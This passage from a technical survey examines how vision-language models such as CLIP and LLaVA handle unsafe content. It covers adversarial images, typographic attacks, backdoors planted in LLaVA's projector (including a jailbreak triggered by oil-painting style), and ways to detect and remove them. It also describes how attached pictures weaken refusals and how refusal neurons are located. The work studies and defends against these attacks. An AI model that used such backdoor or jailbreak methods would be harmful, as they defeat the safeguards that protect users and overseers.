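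s_ij = [(1/n) Σ_k ‖z_k‖ · |θ_kj|] · [(1/m) Σ_k ‖z_i‖ · |θ_ik|]

Here z holds the layer's input activations, n is the number of input units and m the number of output units. The first factor measures how much signal unit j receives, and the second how much unit i sends out. UWM averages this score separately over unsafe and safe examples, giving more weight to units whose activation is steady, and takes the ratio:

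r_ij = s_ij(unsafe) / s_ij(safe)

In each chosen layer, UWM selects the smallest set of weights whose scores add up to 2 percent of the layer's total and multiplies those weights by −1. This reverses their effect, whereas ordinary pruning would set them to zero.

The ratio depends very little on the individual weight. The weights in the second factor are the same for safe and unsafe inputs, so they cancel out, and in the first factor θ_ij is only one term in a long sum. A high ratio mostly means that the weight connects two units that are more active on unsafe content. For the text encoder, D'Incà and colleagues also multiply the ratio by the size of the weight, so the result depends more on the individual weight. Doing the same in the image encoder destroyed the model's ability to match images with captions.

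### What counts as safe

Poppi and colleagues counted a retrieval as correct only if the model found the exact safe counterpart of an unsafe query. A model that chose a different safe caption would fail, so the score mixes safety with accuracy. D'Incà and colleagues introduced SafeGround, a set of scores based on simpler choices within each group of four. Each choice tests whether the model picks the safe image over the unsafe one for a given caption, or the safe caption over the unsafe one for a given image. Other scores combine these choices by type of input, and the strictest, the group score, requires the safe choice all four times.

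| Percent | CLIP | UWM | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe caption: prefers the safe image | 73.1 | 71.2 | 50.1 |
| unsafe caption: prefers the safe image | 5.2 | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| safe image: prefers the safe caption | 87.4 | 91.4 | 81.5 |
| unsafe image: prefers the safe caption | 7.6 | 20.5 | 34.1 |
| group score | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| zero-shot accuracy on 17 datasets | 72.7 | 61.3 | 54.2 |

Safe-CLIP does best on unsafe inputs but is less safe than the original CLIP on safe ones. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that training-based methods make models less safe on safe inputs, although Safe-CLIP is the only such method they test. They suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget useful knowledge. A more direct explanation is that the loss trains the model to move each unsafe image to where its safe counterpart is. A safe caption then ends up about equally close to both, so the 50.1 percent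 in the table is roughly chance. This can still do harm, because a search with a harmless caption may now return the unsafe image.

SafeGround counts an accurate match as a failure when the input is unsafe. CLIP scores only 5.2 percent on unsafe captions because it correctly matches violent captions with violent pictures. A model that assigned similarities at random would get 50 percent in each of the first four rows and 8.3 percent on the group score, a higher group score than any of the three models gets. Damaging a model can therefore make it look safer on unsafe inputs. Damage alone doesn't explain UWM's results, though, because its score for safe images rose from 87.4 to 91.4 percent, further from chance.

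Both methods greatly reduce accuracy. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) attribute this loss to the fixed pairs of safe and unsafe examples. They instead redirect each unsafe concept to the closest safe alternative, so the encoder changes less, and recover up to 8 percent in zero-shot accuracy compared with earlier methods.

### Text encoder or image encoder

Editing only the text encoder with UWM raised the group score from 1.2 to 4.0 percent. Editing only the image encoder lowered it slightly, to 1.0 percent, and editing both raised it to 4.5 percent. Nearly all of the improvement in CLIP therefore comes from editing the text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. The text edit also caused nearly all of the damage. It reduced the share of safe images for which CLIP finds the right caption from 39.8 to 32.5 percent, while the image edit reduced it only to 39.4 percent.

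D'Incà and colleagues also tried editing different types of layer. Each transformer block has an attention part and a two-layer network (MLP) that processes each position separately. Within the attention part, they edited either the value projection, which prepares the information to be moved, or the output projection, which passes on the result. The table shows how often CLIP still found the right caption for a safe image after they edited one type of layer in each encoder.

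| Text encoder layer | Image: first MLP layer | Image: second MLP layer | Image: value | Image: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first MLP layer | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| second MLP layer | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| value | 0.0 | 23.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| output | 0.0 | 32.0 | 28.8 | 32.4 |

Editing the image encoder's first MLP layers breaks the model regardless of which other layers are edited, and editing either type of MLP layer in the text encoder nearly breaks it. A broken model gives no evidence of whether these layers carry unsafe associations. Three image layers can be edited without breaking the model. Editing any of them together with the text encoder's output projections gives a group score of 4.2 to 4.6 percent, so the choice among them matters little for safety.

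### A cleaned encoder inside LLaVA

Poppi and colleagues put Safe-CLIP's image encoder into several LLaVA models and had the models describe three sets of real unsafe pictures. The first two sets contain nudity and pornography, and the third, SMID, shows content such as violence and discrimination. GPT-3.5 classified each description as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe descriptions with the original encoder and with Safe-CLIP.

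| Model | NudeNet | Pictures from web links | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2 → 15.1 | 45.3 → 9.1 | 23.3 → 7.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 65.8 → 12.3 | 41.5 → 8.3 | 19.5 → 4.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 66.4 → 10.0 | 46.4 → 6.8 | 24.6 → 11.7 |

Changing the encoder is therefore enough to stop most unsafe descriptions, even though the backbone can still write them. The change lowered the smallest model's score from 1,513 to 1,268 on the perception part of MME and from 54.8 to 50.4 percent on AI2D, a test with diagrams.

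D'Incà and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-13B with the artificial pictures from ViSU. The share of unsafe descriptions fell from 31.7 percent to 21.9 percent with UWM, 8.0 percent with Safe-CLIP and 3.5 percent with UWM applied on top of Safe-CLIP. Safe-CLIP had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 165,000 groups from the same collection.

UWM's result is still surprising, because its edit to the image encoder did not improve CLIP's group score. One possible reason is that SafeGround compares a single vector for the whole picture with a caption, while LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch. Another is that the descriptions got worse, as their similarity to reference captions fell from 0.26 to 0.23 on METEOR, a standard measure of overlap in wording. In either case, a safety score for CLIP does not reliably predict how the same edit will affect LLaVA.

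### Hardening the encoder against altered images

An encoder can also fail on a picture that looks harmless. By changing each pixel very slightly, an attacker can make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell all one's stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder against this with a method called FARE. For each picture x, they search for the altered version z that moves the encoder's output most, then train the encoder to undo that movement:

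L = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. An ε of 4/255 means four steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The target is always the original encoder's output for the unaltered picture, so LLaVA's existing projector can still use the new vectors. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify altered pictures correctly, using only the names of ImageNet's classes. It did not account for the length of the vectors, which LLaVA's projector depends on.

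All 150 attacks at strength 4/255 made LLaVA produce the attacker's sentence when it used its original encoder. Replacing that encoder with a FARE encoder trained at the same strength, without changing the projector or backbone, stopped all of them. The replacement also lowered accuracy from 74.5 to 68.3 percent on ordinary questions about photographs and from 37.1 to 27.6 percent on questions about text in pictures. With TeCoA, accuracy on the text questions was 20.7 percent.

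In the same study, Schlarmann and colleagues separated the picture's effect on harmful answers from the effect of the typed request. They typed 40 harmful requests and attached either an ordinary picture or one altered to make the model comply.

| Picture | Harmful answers, original CLIP | Harmful answers, FARE |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| altered, 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
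| altered, 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| altered, 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

At an attack strength of 16/255, the altered picture adds 12 harmful answers with the original encoder but only 2 with FARE, the hardened encoder. FARE doesn't reduce the dozen or so harmful answers that LLaVA gives with an ordinary picture, because the typed request bypasses the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that they tried only one method of attack here and may have overestimated the protection.

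### Attention heads that read text in pictures

CLIP can also mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "goose" on the photo. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this to a few attention heads. CLIP's image encoder has an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches and becomes the vector for the whole picture. Using linear probes, the researchers found that information about the object builds up in the class token gradually from layer to layer, while information about the written word appears abruptly in the second half of the encoder.

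One method makes the vision encoder less easily misled by text in pictures by switching off some of its attention heads. It ranks the heads by the share of the class token's attention to image patches that falls on patches with text. Starting with the highest-ranked head, it switches off one at a time and keeps each change that improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped. It never selected more than 10.1 percent of a model's heads. In one CLIP model, accuracy on RTA-100, a set of pictures with misleading text, rose from 54.4 to 71.0 percent, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 79.8 to 79.5 percent. In a model that detects skin cancer, misleading text had lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off heads recovered up to 19.3 points.

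The search needs pictures with known labels, but Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the heads without labels. They break each head's output into simpler features and look for those that respond to patches with text, or to otherwise unrelated pictures. Averaged over five CLIP models, the first approach raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1 to 70.8 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for *Dyslexify*. Suppressing a head only when its output is stronger than usual for a picture without text kept most of the benefit and reduced the loss on ordinary pictures.

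In the smallest model, scrambled letters and real words produced almost the same ranking of heads, so these heads seem to detect the shapes of writing, whether or not the word misleads. Liu and colleagues found similar heads in the vision encoders of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models.

*Dyslexify* gives the clearest case of a behaviour concentrated in the vision encoder, but its result may not carry over to LLaVA. It stops the attention heads it targets from writing to the class token but doesn't change their effect on the patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5 sends the patch vectors to its language backbone, so information about a word on a picture can still reach the backbone. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit for models that use more than the class token.

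*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) disputes that the encoder is at fault. CLIP almost always resisted the attack when the possible answers mentioned both the object and the writing, for example a stingray with the words "tape player" on it. The encoder had evidently picked up both, but the short answers gave CLIP no way to express that. More informative prompts also helped LLaVA. Switching off heads is therefore not the only way to stop the error. A practical drawback of the CLIP prompts is that whoever writes the answers has to know what the writing says.

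### The cost of not seeing

If a vision encoder ignores unsafe content, the language backbone receives no information about it. If Safe-CLIP's redirection worked perfectly on everything LLaVA receives, an unsafe picture and its safe counterpart would produce the same input, and no later part of the model could tell them apart. A content moderator could not use such a model to find violent images, and a user who asked whether a picture was suitable for children would get the wrong answer. In one of Poppi and colleagues' examples, Safe-CLIP matched a sexual picture with a harmless but false caption about a blonde girl enjoying music with headphones.

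Switching off the heads that read text has a similar drawback, because it can also stop the model from reading useful text such as road signs and medicine labels. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where manipulation is a bigger danger than failing to read text.

According to Poppi and colleagues, the repair has an advantage over separate filters because nobody can disable it just by changing the program that runs the model. But the original CLIP is public, and LLaVA's projector and backbone still work with it, so anyone with the model's files can put the old encoder back.

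*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead keeps unsafe content recognisable. It trains a version of CLIP to treat unsafe content as a special case of its safe counterpart and to place the two in separate regions of its embedding space. This separation lets the model steer unsafe queries towards safe results and classify content as safe or unsafe.

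## A hidden trigger stored only in the projector

The faults in CLIP and OpenVLA arose during ordinary training, so nobody knows for certain which weights hold them. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a behaviour in weights they choose. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) wrote new information into a small set of a language model's weights, then tested whether localization methods could find those weights.

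A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a coloured patch on a picture. Someone plants it by adding training examples that pair the trigger with an unwanted answer. If a researcher trains only one part of a VLM on these examples and freezes the rest, the backdoored model differs from the original only in that part.

### Four planted behaviours

*ProjLens* (2026) describes such an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers trained only the projector, on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, and made four versions of the model. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that produced the planted behaviour, and scores on two general tests, MathVista (maths problems with pictures) and POPE (questions about whether an object is in a picture).

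| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Success, percent | MathVista | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | | | 24.3 | 80.2 |
| refuses to answer | noise over the whole picture | 91.8 | 21.9 | 80.9 |
| adds a fixed sentence to the caption | green patch | 98.3 | 23.9 | 79.2 |
| describes a flying pink elephant | icon | 97.0 | 23.9 | 82.2 |
| goes along with harmful requests (jailbreak) | oil-painting style | 82.0 | 17.7 | 62.5 |

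The projector can therefore store the link between the trigger and each of the four behaviours. Only the jailbreak version lost much general ability. The frozen backbone still generates the answer, and it could already refuse before the training.

Backdoors in text models reuse existing abilities in a similar way. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. Earlier work on the same models found that the trigger uses the components that normally produce those languages.

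The jailbreak version is a less clear case of a planted behaviour, because much of the backdoor is an exception to refusals the model learned in the same training. With ordinary pictures, the original LLaVA gave harmless answers to only 25 percent of the harmful requests and the trained version to 99.2 percent, so the ordinary training examples had evidently taught it to refuse. With oil paintings, the trained version gave harmless answers to 28.9 percent, close to the original model's 25 percent.

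### Looking for the trigger in the projector's output

The researchers first checked whether the projector's output shows that a trigger is present. They averaged the output vectors for each picture and trained a small classifier on these averages to tell triggered pictures from clean ones. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, ranged from 71 to 98 percent for the four backdoors. For two triggers that the model had failed to learn, a very small patch and weak noise in one spot, the scores were 19 and 56 percent.

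*ProjLens* concludes that a backdoor works only if the projector makes the trigger separable. But separability and attack success seem only loosely linked, since the icon had the lowest F1 score of the four triggers (71 percent) but a success rate of 97 percent. The classifier may have missed the small icon because its input was averaged over all the patches. A high F1 score also doesn't show that the projector learned to recognise the trigger. CLIP's features probably distinguish oil paintings from photographs before any backdoor training, and the researchers report no probe of the original projector for comparison.

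Even a trigger signal that the model has learned may have no effect on its answers. Antoun and colleagues found features in the attention and MLP layers that detected the trigger phrase almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. The features that could stop the change when switched off were in the residual stream, the running total of vectors that each layer adds to.

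### The search for trigger neurons

The hidden layer of LLaVA's projector has 4,096 neurons. The researchers measured each neuron's average activation, and how often the activation was positive, on clean and on triggered pictures. The distributions for the two sets of pictures were almost the same, so the researchers concluded that the projector has no dedicated trigger neurons.

This comparison could easily miss a few neurons that react strongly to the trigger, because ten out of 4,096 would barely change the overall distribution. The published comparison also covers only the refusal version, whose trigger affects the whole image.

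Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, provide better evidence. They also trained only the projector, then restored some of its output channels to their original values. A channel is one row of a weight matrix with its constant, so in the first layer it corresponds to one neuron. To choose channels, they multiplied each channel's output u by two numbers:

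u′ = u · θ · (1 + δ)

They searched for small disturbances δ that made the model worse on clean pictures, then adjusted θ, a value between 0 and 1, to limit the damage. Channels that ended up with a low θ were the most fragile, so they restored those. The method needs the original projector and some clean pictures, but not the trigger.

Averaged over six kinds of attack on image captioning, the success rates in percent were:

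| Model | No repair | Random channels restored | Fragile channels restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.1 | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.5 | 41.0 | 0.5 |

In LLaVA, restoring randomly chosen channels worked well against most of the attacks. This suggests that the backdoor depends on many channels together, because a random choice would usually miss the backdoor if only a handful of channels held it. Restoring the fragile channels worked better, especially in Qwen3-VL, so the backdoor isn't spread evenly across channels.

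In text-only models, switching off a small set of neurons can stop a backdoor. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an on-off switch for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, with a loss that rewarded stopping the backdoor while switching off as few neurons as possible. Switching off 0.42 percent of the neurons reduced the rate of a planted refusal from 100 percent to 0 on the kind of data used to plant it, and to 0.4 percent on other data. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems hardly changed, at 72.0 percent compared with 72.5.

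This is compatible with the result for LLaVA's projector. Yu and colleagues looked for a set of neurons whose joint removal stops the behaviour, whereas *ProjLens* looked for neurons that individually react to the trigger. The projector could contain a small set whose removal stops the behaviour even if no single neuron reacts noticeably to the trigger.

### Splitting the weight change into components

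The researchers then examined the difference between the projector's weights before and after training. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such difference as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how much of the input lies along the direction v and adds a proportional amount of output along the direction u. The singular value σ sets the component's strength, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest.

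Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) had already found in *Watch the Weights* that strong components in text models often correspond to newly learned behaviours. By monitoring the top 20 directions of each matrix they examined, they detected 93 to 100 percent of backdoor uses, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary inputs. The strongest component isn't always the relevant one. In one of their models, the direction that cleanly separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

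In LLaVA's projector, no component stood out by its size. The strongest component of the change to the second layer accounted for a little under half of the total variance in the jailbreak version and about 20 percent in the others. *ProjLens* calls this diffuse, but an even spread across the layer's 4,096 components would give each about 0.02 percent.

### Removing a few components

To test whether the backdoor depends on the strongest components, the researchers subtracted the first k of them from one layer:

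W_repaired = W_after − (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

The table shows results for k = 1. The refusal row gives accuracy on questions about pictures, and the jailbreak row gives the percentage of harmless answers. The other two rows give CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches those written by people. The last three columns are for triggered pictures.

| Planted behaviour | Original, clean pictures | Trained, clean pictures | Trained, triggered | One component removed, first layer | One component removed, second layer |
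|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 57.9 | 66.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 65.6 |
| jailbreak | 25.0 | 99.2 | 28.9 | 86.9 | 37.9 |
| pink elephant | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| added sentence | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

For the refusal version, removing one component of the second layer raised accuracy from 6.0 to 65.6 percent, close to the trained model's accuracy on clean pictures. That component consists of 8,193 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the whole matrix. Removing two components from either layer gave 70.5 percent. The percentages appear to come from 183 questions, so the difference between 65.6 and 70.5 percent would be only nine answers.

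The two layers work in series, like the parts of the invented chain model, so repairing either one can stop the refusal. For the jailbreak version, the first layer was the better one to repair. Removing one component there raised the share of harmless answers from 28.9 to 86.9 percent, far above the original model's 25 percent. The edit therefore kept most of the newly learned refusals and extended them to oil paintings. Removing more components gradually lowered the share to 76 percent, presumably because this also removed some of the learned refusal behaviour.

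Removal worked less well on the captions. For the pink elephant, removing up to five components never raised the score above 0.42, about half the original model's score on clean pictures. For the added sentence, the score stayed between 0.31 and 0.42.

CIDEr is a poor test of whether the edit removed the added sentence. Training had raised the score on clean pictures from 0.24 to 0.92, probably by teaching the model to write in the style of the reference captions. An edit that removed the sentence together with that style could leave the score near 0.24, which would look like a failure. The researchers don't report how often the sentence still appeared after the edit.

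They also tried the reverse with the refusal version, adding the strongest components to the original projector. Adding one component per layer produced no refusals, but adding three per layer produced refusals on 75.4 percent of triggered pictures. Breaking the backdoor therefore took fewer components than rebuilding it. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with neurons. Removing 0.42 percent of them stopped the planted refusal in Llama, but the smallest working copy of the backdoor they found used 1.7 percent.

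Anyone who has the original projector could also restore it in full. This would certainly remove the backdoor, but it would also undo the gains from useful training, such as the rise in accuracy from 57.9 to 66.7 percent. Further training on clean data is unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tried it on LLaVA, it almost completely removed three of their six captioning backdoors and left the other three nearly untouched.

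### A shift in a shared direction

To see how the trained projector produces the behaviour, the researchers ran the same picture through the old and new projectors and subtracted the outputs to get one difference vector for each of the 576 patches. They then applied SVD to each picture's differences separately. The first component contains one direction for the whole picture and the distance each patch moves along it.

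The direction was nearly the same for every picture, with or without a trigger. The average similarity between clean and triggered pictures was 0.92 for the refusal version and at least 0.99 for the others, where 1 means identical. In the refusal version, this direction matched tokens in the backbone's vocabulary such as "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the planted refusal.

The distance each patch moved correlated with the norm (the length) of its feature vector from the encoder, with a correlation above 0.95. *ProjLens* therefore proposes that the projector pushes every picture towards the planted answer, and that a trigger changes the norms of some patch vectors so that they move far enough for the model to give that answer.

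The refusal version's behaviour on clean pictures fits this explanation. The typical probability it gave each token of the planted refusal rose from 13.3 to 50.9 percent on clean pictures, compared with 97.1 percent on triggered ones. The model still answers clean pictures normally because, at 50.9 percent per token, a 20-token sentence has a total probability of only about one in 700,000.

The correlation with the norm is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary training could produce much the same correlation. If a layer's weights change by ΔW, doubling an input vector's length doubles the shift in the layer's output, whatever the layer has learned. The researchers report no projector trained only on clean data for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the captioning or question-answering task. A more direct test would be to lengthen the patch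 vectors of clean pictures and see whether the planted behaviour appears.

### Concentrated in a module, a neuron or a direction

Whether this backdoor counts as concentrated depends on the unit of analysis. It is stored entirely in the projector, which has 0.3 percent of LLaVA's weights. Within the projector, it seems to be spread over many neurons, but removing one or two directions of the weight change is enough to stop the refusal version.

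A single direction can involve every neuron because the component σuvᵀ changes the weight in row i and column j by σuᵢvⱼ. In the second layer, u and v each have 4,096 entries, so a σ of 1.7, about the highest value outside the jailbreak version, changes a typical weight by only 0.0004. No single neuron changes much, but the small changes all push the output in the same direction.

Backdoors in other kinds of model can also depend on one direction. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied image classifiers built like CLIP's image encoder. They subtracted the average activations for clean pictures from the average for pictures containing the trigger, then removed the resulting direction from the weights. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 82.8 to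 82.0 percent.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that backdoor directions in text models also overlap with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one model, removing the backdoor direction alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 points. Protecting four refusal directions and correcting the remaining drift layer by layer reduced the increase to 5.8 points. Planted refusals were the hardest to remove because they resemble the refusals that the method is meant to keep. Up to 15.5 percent of these attacks still succeeded.

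Repairing the refusal version of LLaVA could have a similar side effect on harmful requests that come with a picture, but *ProjLens* did not test this.

### What training only the projector leaves open

Only the projector was trainable in these experiments, so the backdoor had to be stored there. The result shows that a projector can store a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would end up there if the backbone were also trainable, as in the second stage of LLaVA's training. Other parts can store backdoors too. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLMs, includes an attack called BadVision that changes only the vision encoder.

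Researchers could compare versions of a model in which different parts are trainable. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) did this in text models by freezing individual modules while planting a backdoor and measuring how well the backdoor still formed. According to the paper, freezing a module should lead to a different mechanism, so a backdoor in LLaVA's projector may work differently from one that forms when the backbone is also trainable.

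The training method also affects how easily researchers can find a planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and made the quirks about equally frequent within each group of models. Methods that read behaviours from a model's activations often did worse when the quirk was mixed into normal training than when it was added afterwards, and usually did much worse when the model had learned the quirk from another model's answers. So a backdoor planted in a separate round of training, like those in LLaVA's projector, may be easier to find than a fault that developed during ordinary training.

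## Refusal inside the language backbone, for text and for images

A backbone that has learned to refuse harmful text requests often stops refusing when the same requests come with a picture. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured this on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests paired with harmless pictures that aren't needed to understand them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the requests as text alone and to 61.5 percent with the pictures attached.

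A blank picture did almost as much damage (56.9 percent), so the content of the pictures can't be the main cause. The backbone's weights are the same with and without a picture. Only the vectors it processes differ, which is why much of the research on this problem is on activations inside the backbone.

### How a picture shifts the activations

Liu and colleagues compared activations at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Activations from text-only prompts formed one cluster and those from prompts with pictures formed another, even when the pictures were blank or noisy. The researchers suggest that the backbone learned to refuse using activations in the text cluster, and that this training doesn't carry over to the picture cluster.

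Their correction, CMRM, moves the activation back each time the model runs:

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the activation with the actual picture, h_t the activation for the typed request alone, and h_c the activation for the request with a meaningless picture. The difference h_t − h_c estimates the effect of having any picture at all, and α sets how much of that effect to undo. A later equation in the paper subtracts this difference, which would move the activation further from the text-only activation and is presumably a mistake. The method doesn't change the vision encoder, the projector or the backbone's weights.

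Using a separate correction for each request reduced LLaVA's unsafe answers from 61.5 to 3.2 percent and lowered its ScienceQA accuracy only from 68.0 to 66.1 percent. A single direction estimated from many requests worked nearly as well, leaving 5.4 percent of answers unsafe. The correction has to cover most of the backbone. In a test of different layer ranges, correcting all 32 layers left 4.3 percent of answers unsafe, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.9 percent.

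VLSafe is an easy test for this method because the typed request contains all the harm, so a model that ignored the picture would do well. If the same blank picture serves as both the actual picture and the meaningless one, h_o equals h_c, and with α = 1 the formula returns the text-only activation.

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied requests in which the picture carries part of the harm, such as a photo of a bomb with a question about how to make "this product". They made a text version of each request by replacing the picture with a caption written by the model itself. They trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 90 percent for the text versions but only about 65 percent for the versions with pictures. When a probe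 was trained on text, it classified about 70 percent of the unsafe requests with pictures as safe.

Zou and colleagues conclude that a picture moves the activations of harmful requests towards those of safe ones. They define a safety direction s, which is the average activation for safe text minus the average for unsafe text. The shift m is the activation x with the picture minus the activation with the caption. For attacks that succeeded, the average shift had a cosine similarity to s above 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for attacks that failed. Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along s:

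x′ = x − ((m · s) / ‖s‖²) s

Taking the dot product of both sides with s shows that x′ · s equals the value for the caption version. The corrected activation therefore takes its position on the safety direction from the caption and everything else from the picture. The correction can only be as good as the caption, and it can't help if the encoder misses the dangerous object.

On FigStep, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5's ASR from 62.4 to 8.5 percent. ECSO, an earlier method that replaces the picture with a caption when the model judges its own first answer unsafe, reached 9.7 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from putting the picture's content into words. ShiftDC's advantage is that the model keeps the picture. On MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 30.4 with ShiftDC, 25.4 with ECSO and 30.5 with neither.

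Results on MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 types of request, suggest that the correction only restores refusals the backbone already gave to plain-text requests. For generated pictures with text on them, the average attack success rate fell from 70.5 to 43.6 percent. In the eight categories that Zou and colleagues list separately, it fell from 53.3 to 10.3 percent, and the overall averages imply that it stayed at about 97 percent in the other five. The model already complied with about 92 percent of the requests in those five categories when they were plain text, so there were few refusals to restore.

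### Refusals in newer models

Pictures weaken refusals much less in newer models. Li and colleagues, whose search for safety neurons came up earlier, tested ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters on harmful requests. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0 percent of the requests as text, 98.5 percent with a blank picture and 98.1 percent with a harmful picture. In Qwen3-VL-2B, adding a blank picture raised the refusal rate from 85.6 to 95.6 percent. Pictures still weakened refusals in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though less than in older models. It refused 90.7 percent of the requests as text and 76.9 percent with a harmful picture. The test favours the models because Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten had refused as text.

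The newer models refuse less reliably when the harm is only in the picture. Li and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, and refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent, depending on the model. When the picture instead contained the harmful request in writing, the rates ranged from 62 to 100 percent. Written words trigger refusals more reliably than scenes do, even when the words enter through the vision encoder.

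### Safety neurons for text and for pictures

To find out whether the backbone uses the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful pictures, Li and colleagues ran their search once with each. The picture search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe pictures, each paired with the neutral request. Both searches used the same three rounds of probing and activation replacement.

The search using text found 48 to 130 neurons per model, 88 on average, or less than 0.01 percent of the total. Most were in the middle layers. The search using images found only zero to nine, even though it included an additional type of component. Silencing the text neurons by fixing them at their average values on safe inputs lowered refusals of held-out harmful text by 9 to 33 points. It changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

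The table shows refusal rates in percent for six of the ten models. The rates for harmful requests are averages over text alone and text with seven kinds of picture. The last two columns show refusals of the neutral request when it comes with harmful pictures.

| Model | Text neurons | Picture neurons | Harmful requests, text neurons silenced | Harmful pictures, text neurons silenced | Harmful pictures, picture neurons silenced |
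|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 84.8 → 12.8 | 62.1 → 37.6 | 62.1 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98.3 → 87.2 | 89.2 → 74.7 | 89.2 → 96.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89.3 → 40.4 | 55.4 → 31.1 | 55.4 → 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 98.3 → 90.3 | 93.4 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 94.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 98.4 → 71.7 | 89.1 → 62.7 | |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 72.5 → 7.5 | 10.4 → 10.6 | |

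Text safety is more concentrated in some models than in others. Four of the ten models lost more than half of their refusals of harmful requests, while Qwen3.5-9B still refused about 90 percent of such requests. Most refusals remained on the held-out text, so other parts of the backbone must also support them.

Some of the text neurons probably control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Li and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the probability of the first word of standard refusals, such as "I cannot". On a separate set of harmful text requests, silencing the neurons selected in Gemma lowered the refusal rate by 23.5 points when refusals were counted with a phrase list, but by only 2 points when GPT-4o judged the responses. The model usually still refused, but with different wording.

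The small number of picture neurons is also hard to interpret. Silencing the only one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusals by 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection, but didn't lower them on pictures from other sources. A single source, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5 percent of the harmful pictures, so the search may have found neurons that respond to features of that source. The search found no picture neurons in GLM, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because GLM refused only 5.7 percent of the harmful pictures. The same result in Gemma is stronger evidence, because Gemma refused more than 90 percent.

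Refusals of harmful pictures seem to depend partly on the text neurons. Silencing them lowered the refusal rate for harmful pictures paired with the neutral request by about 20 percentage points on average. Silencing the picture neurons raised that rate by about 5 percentage points on average, with large differences between models.

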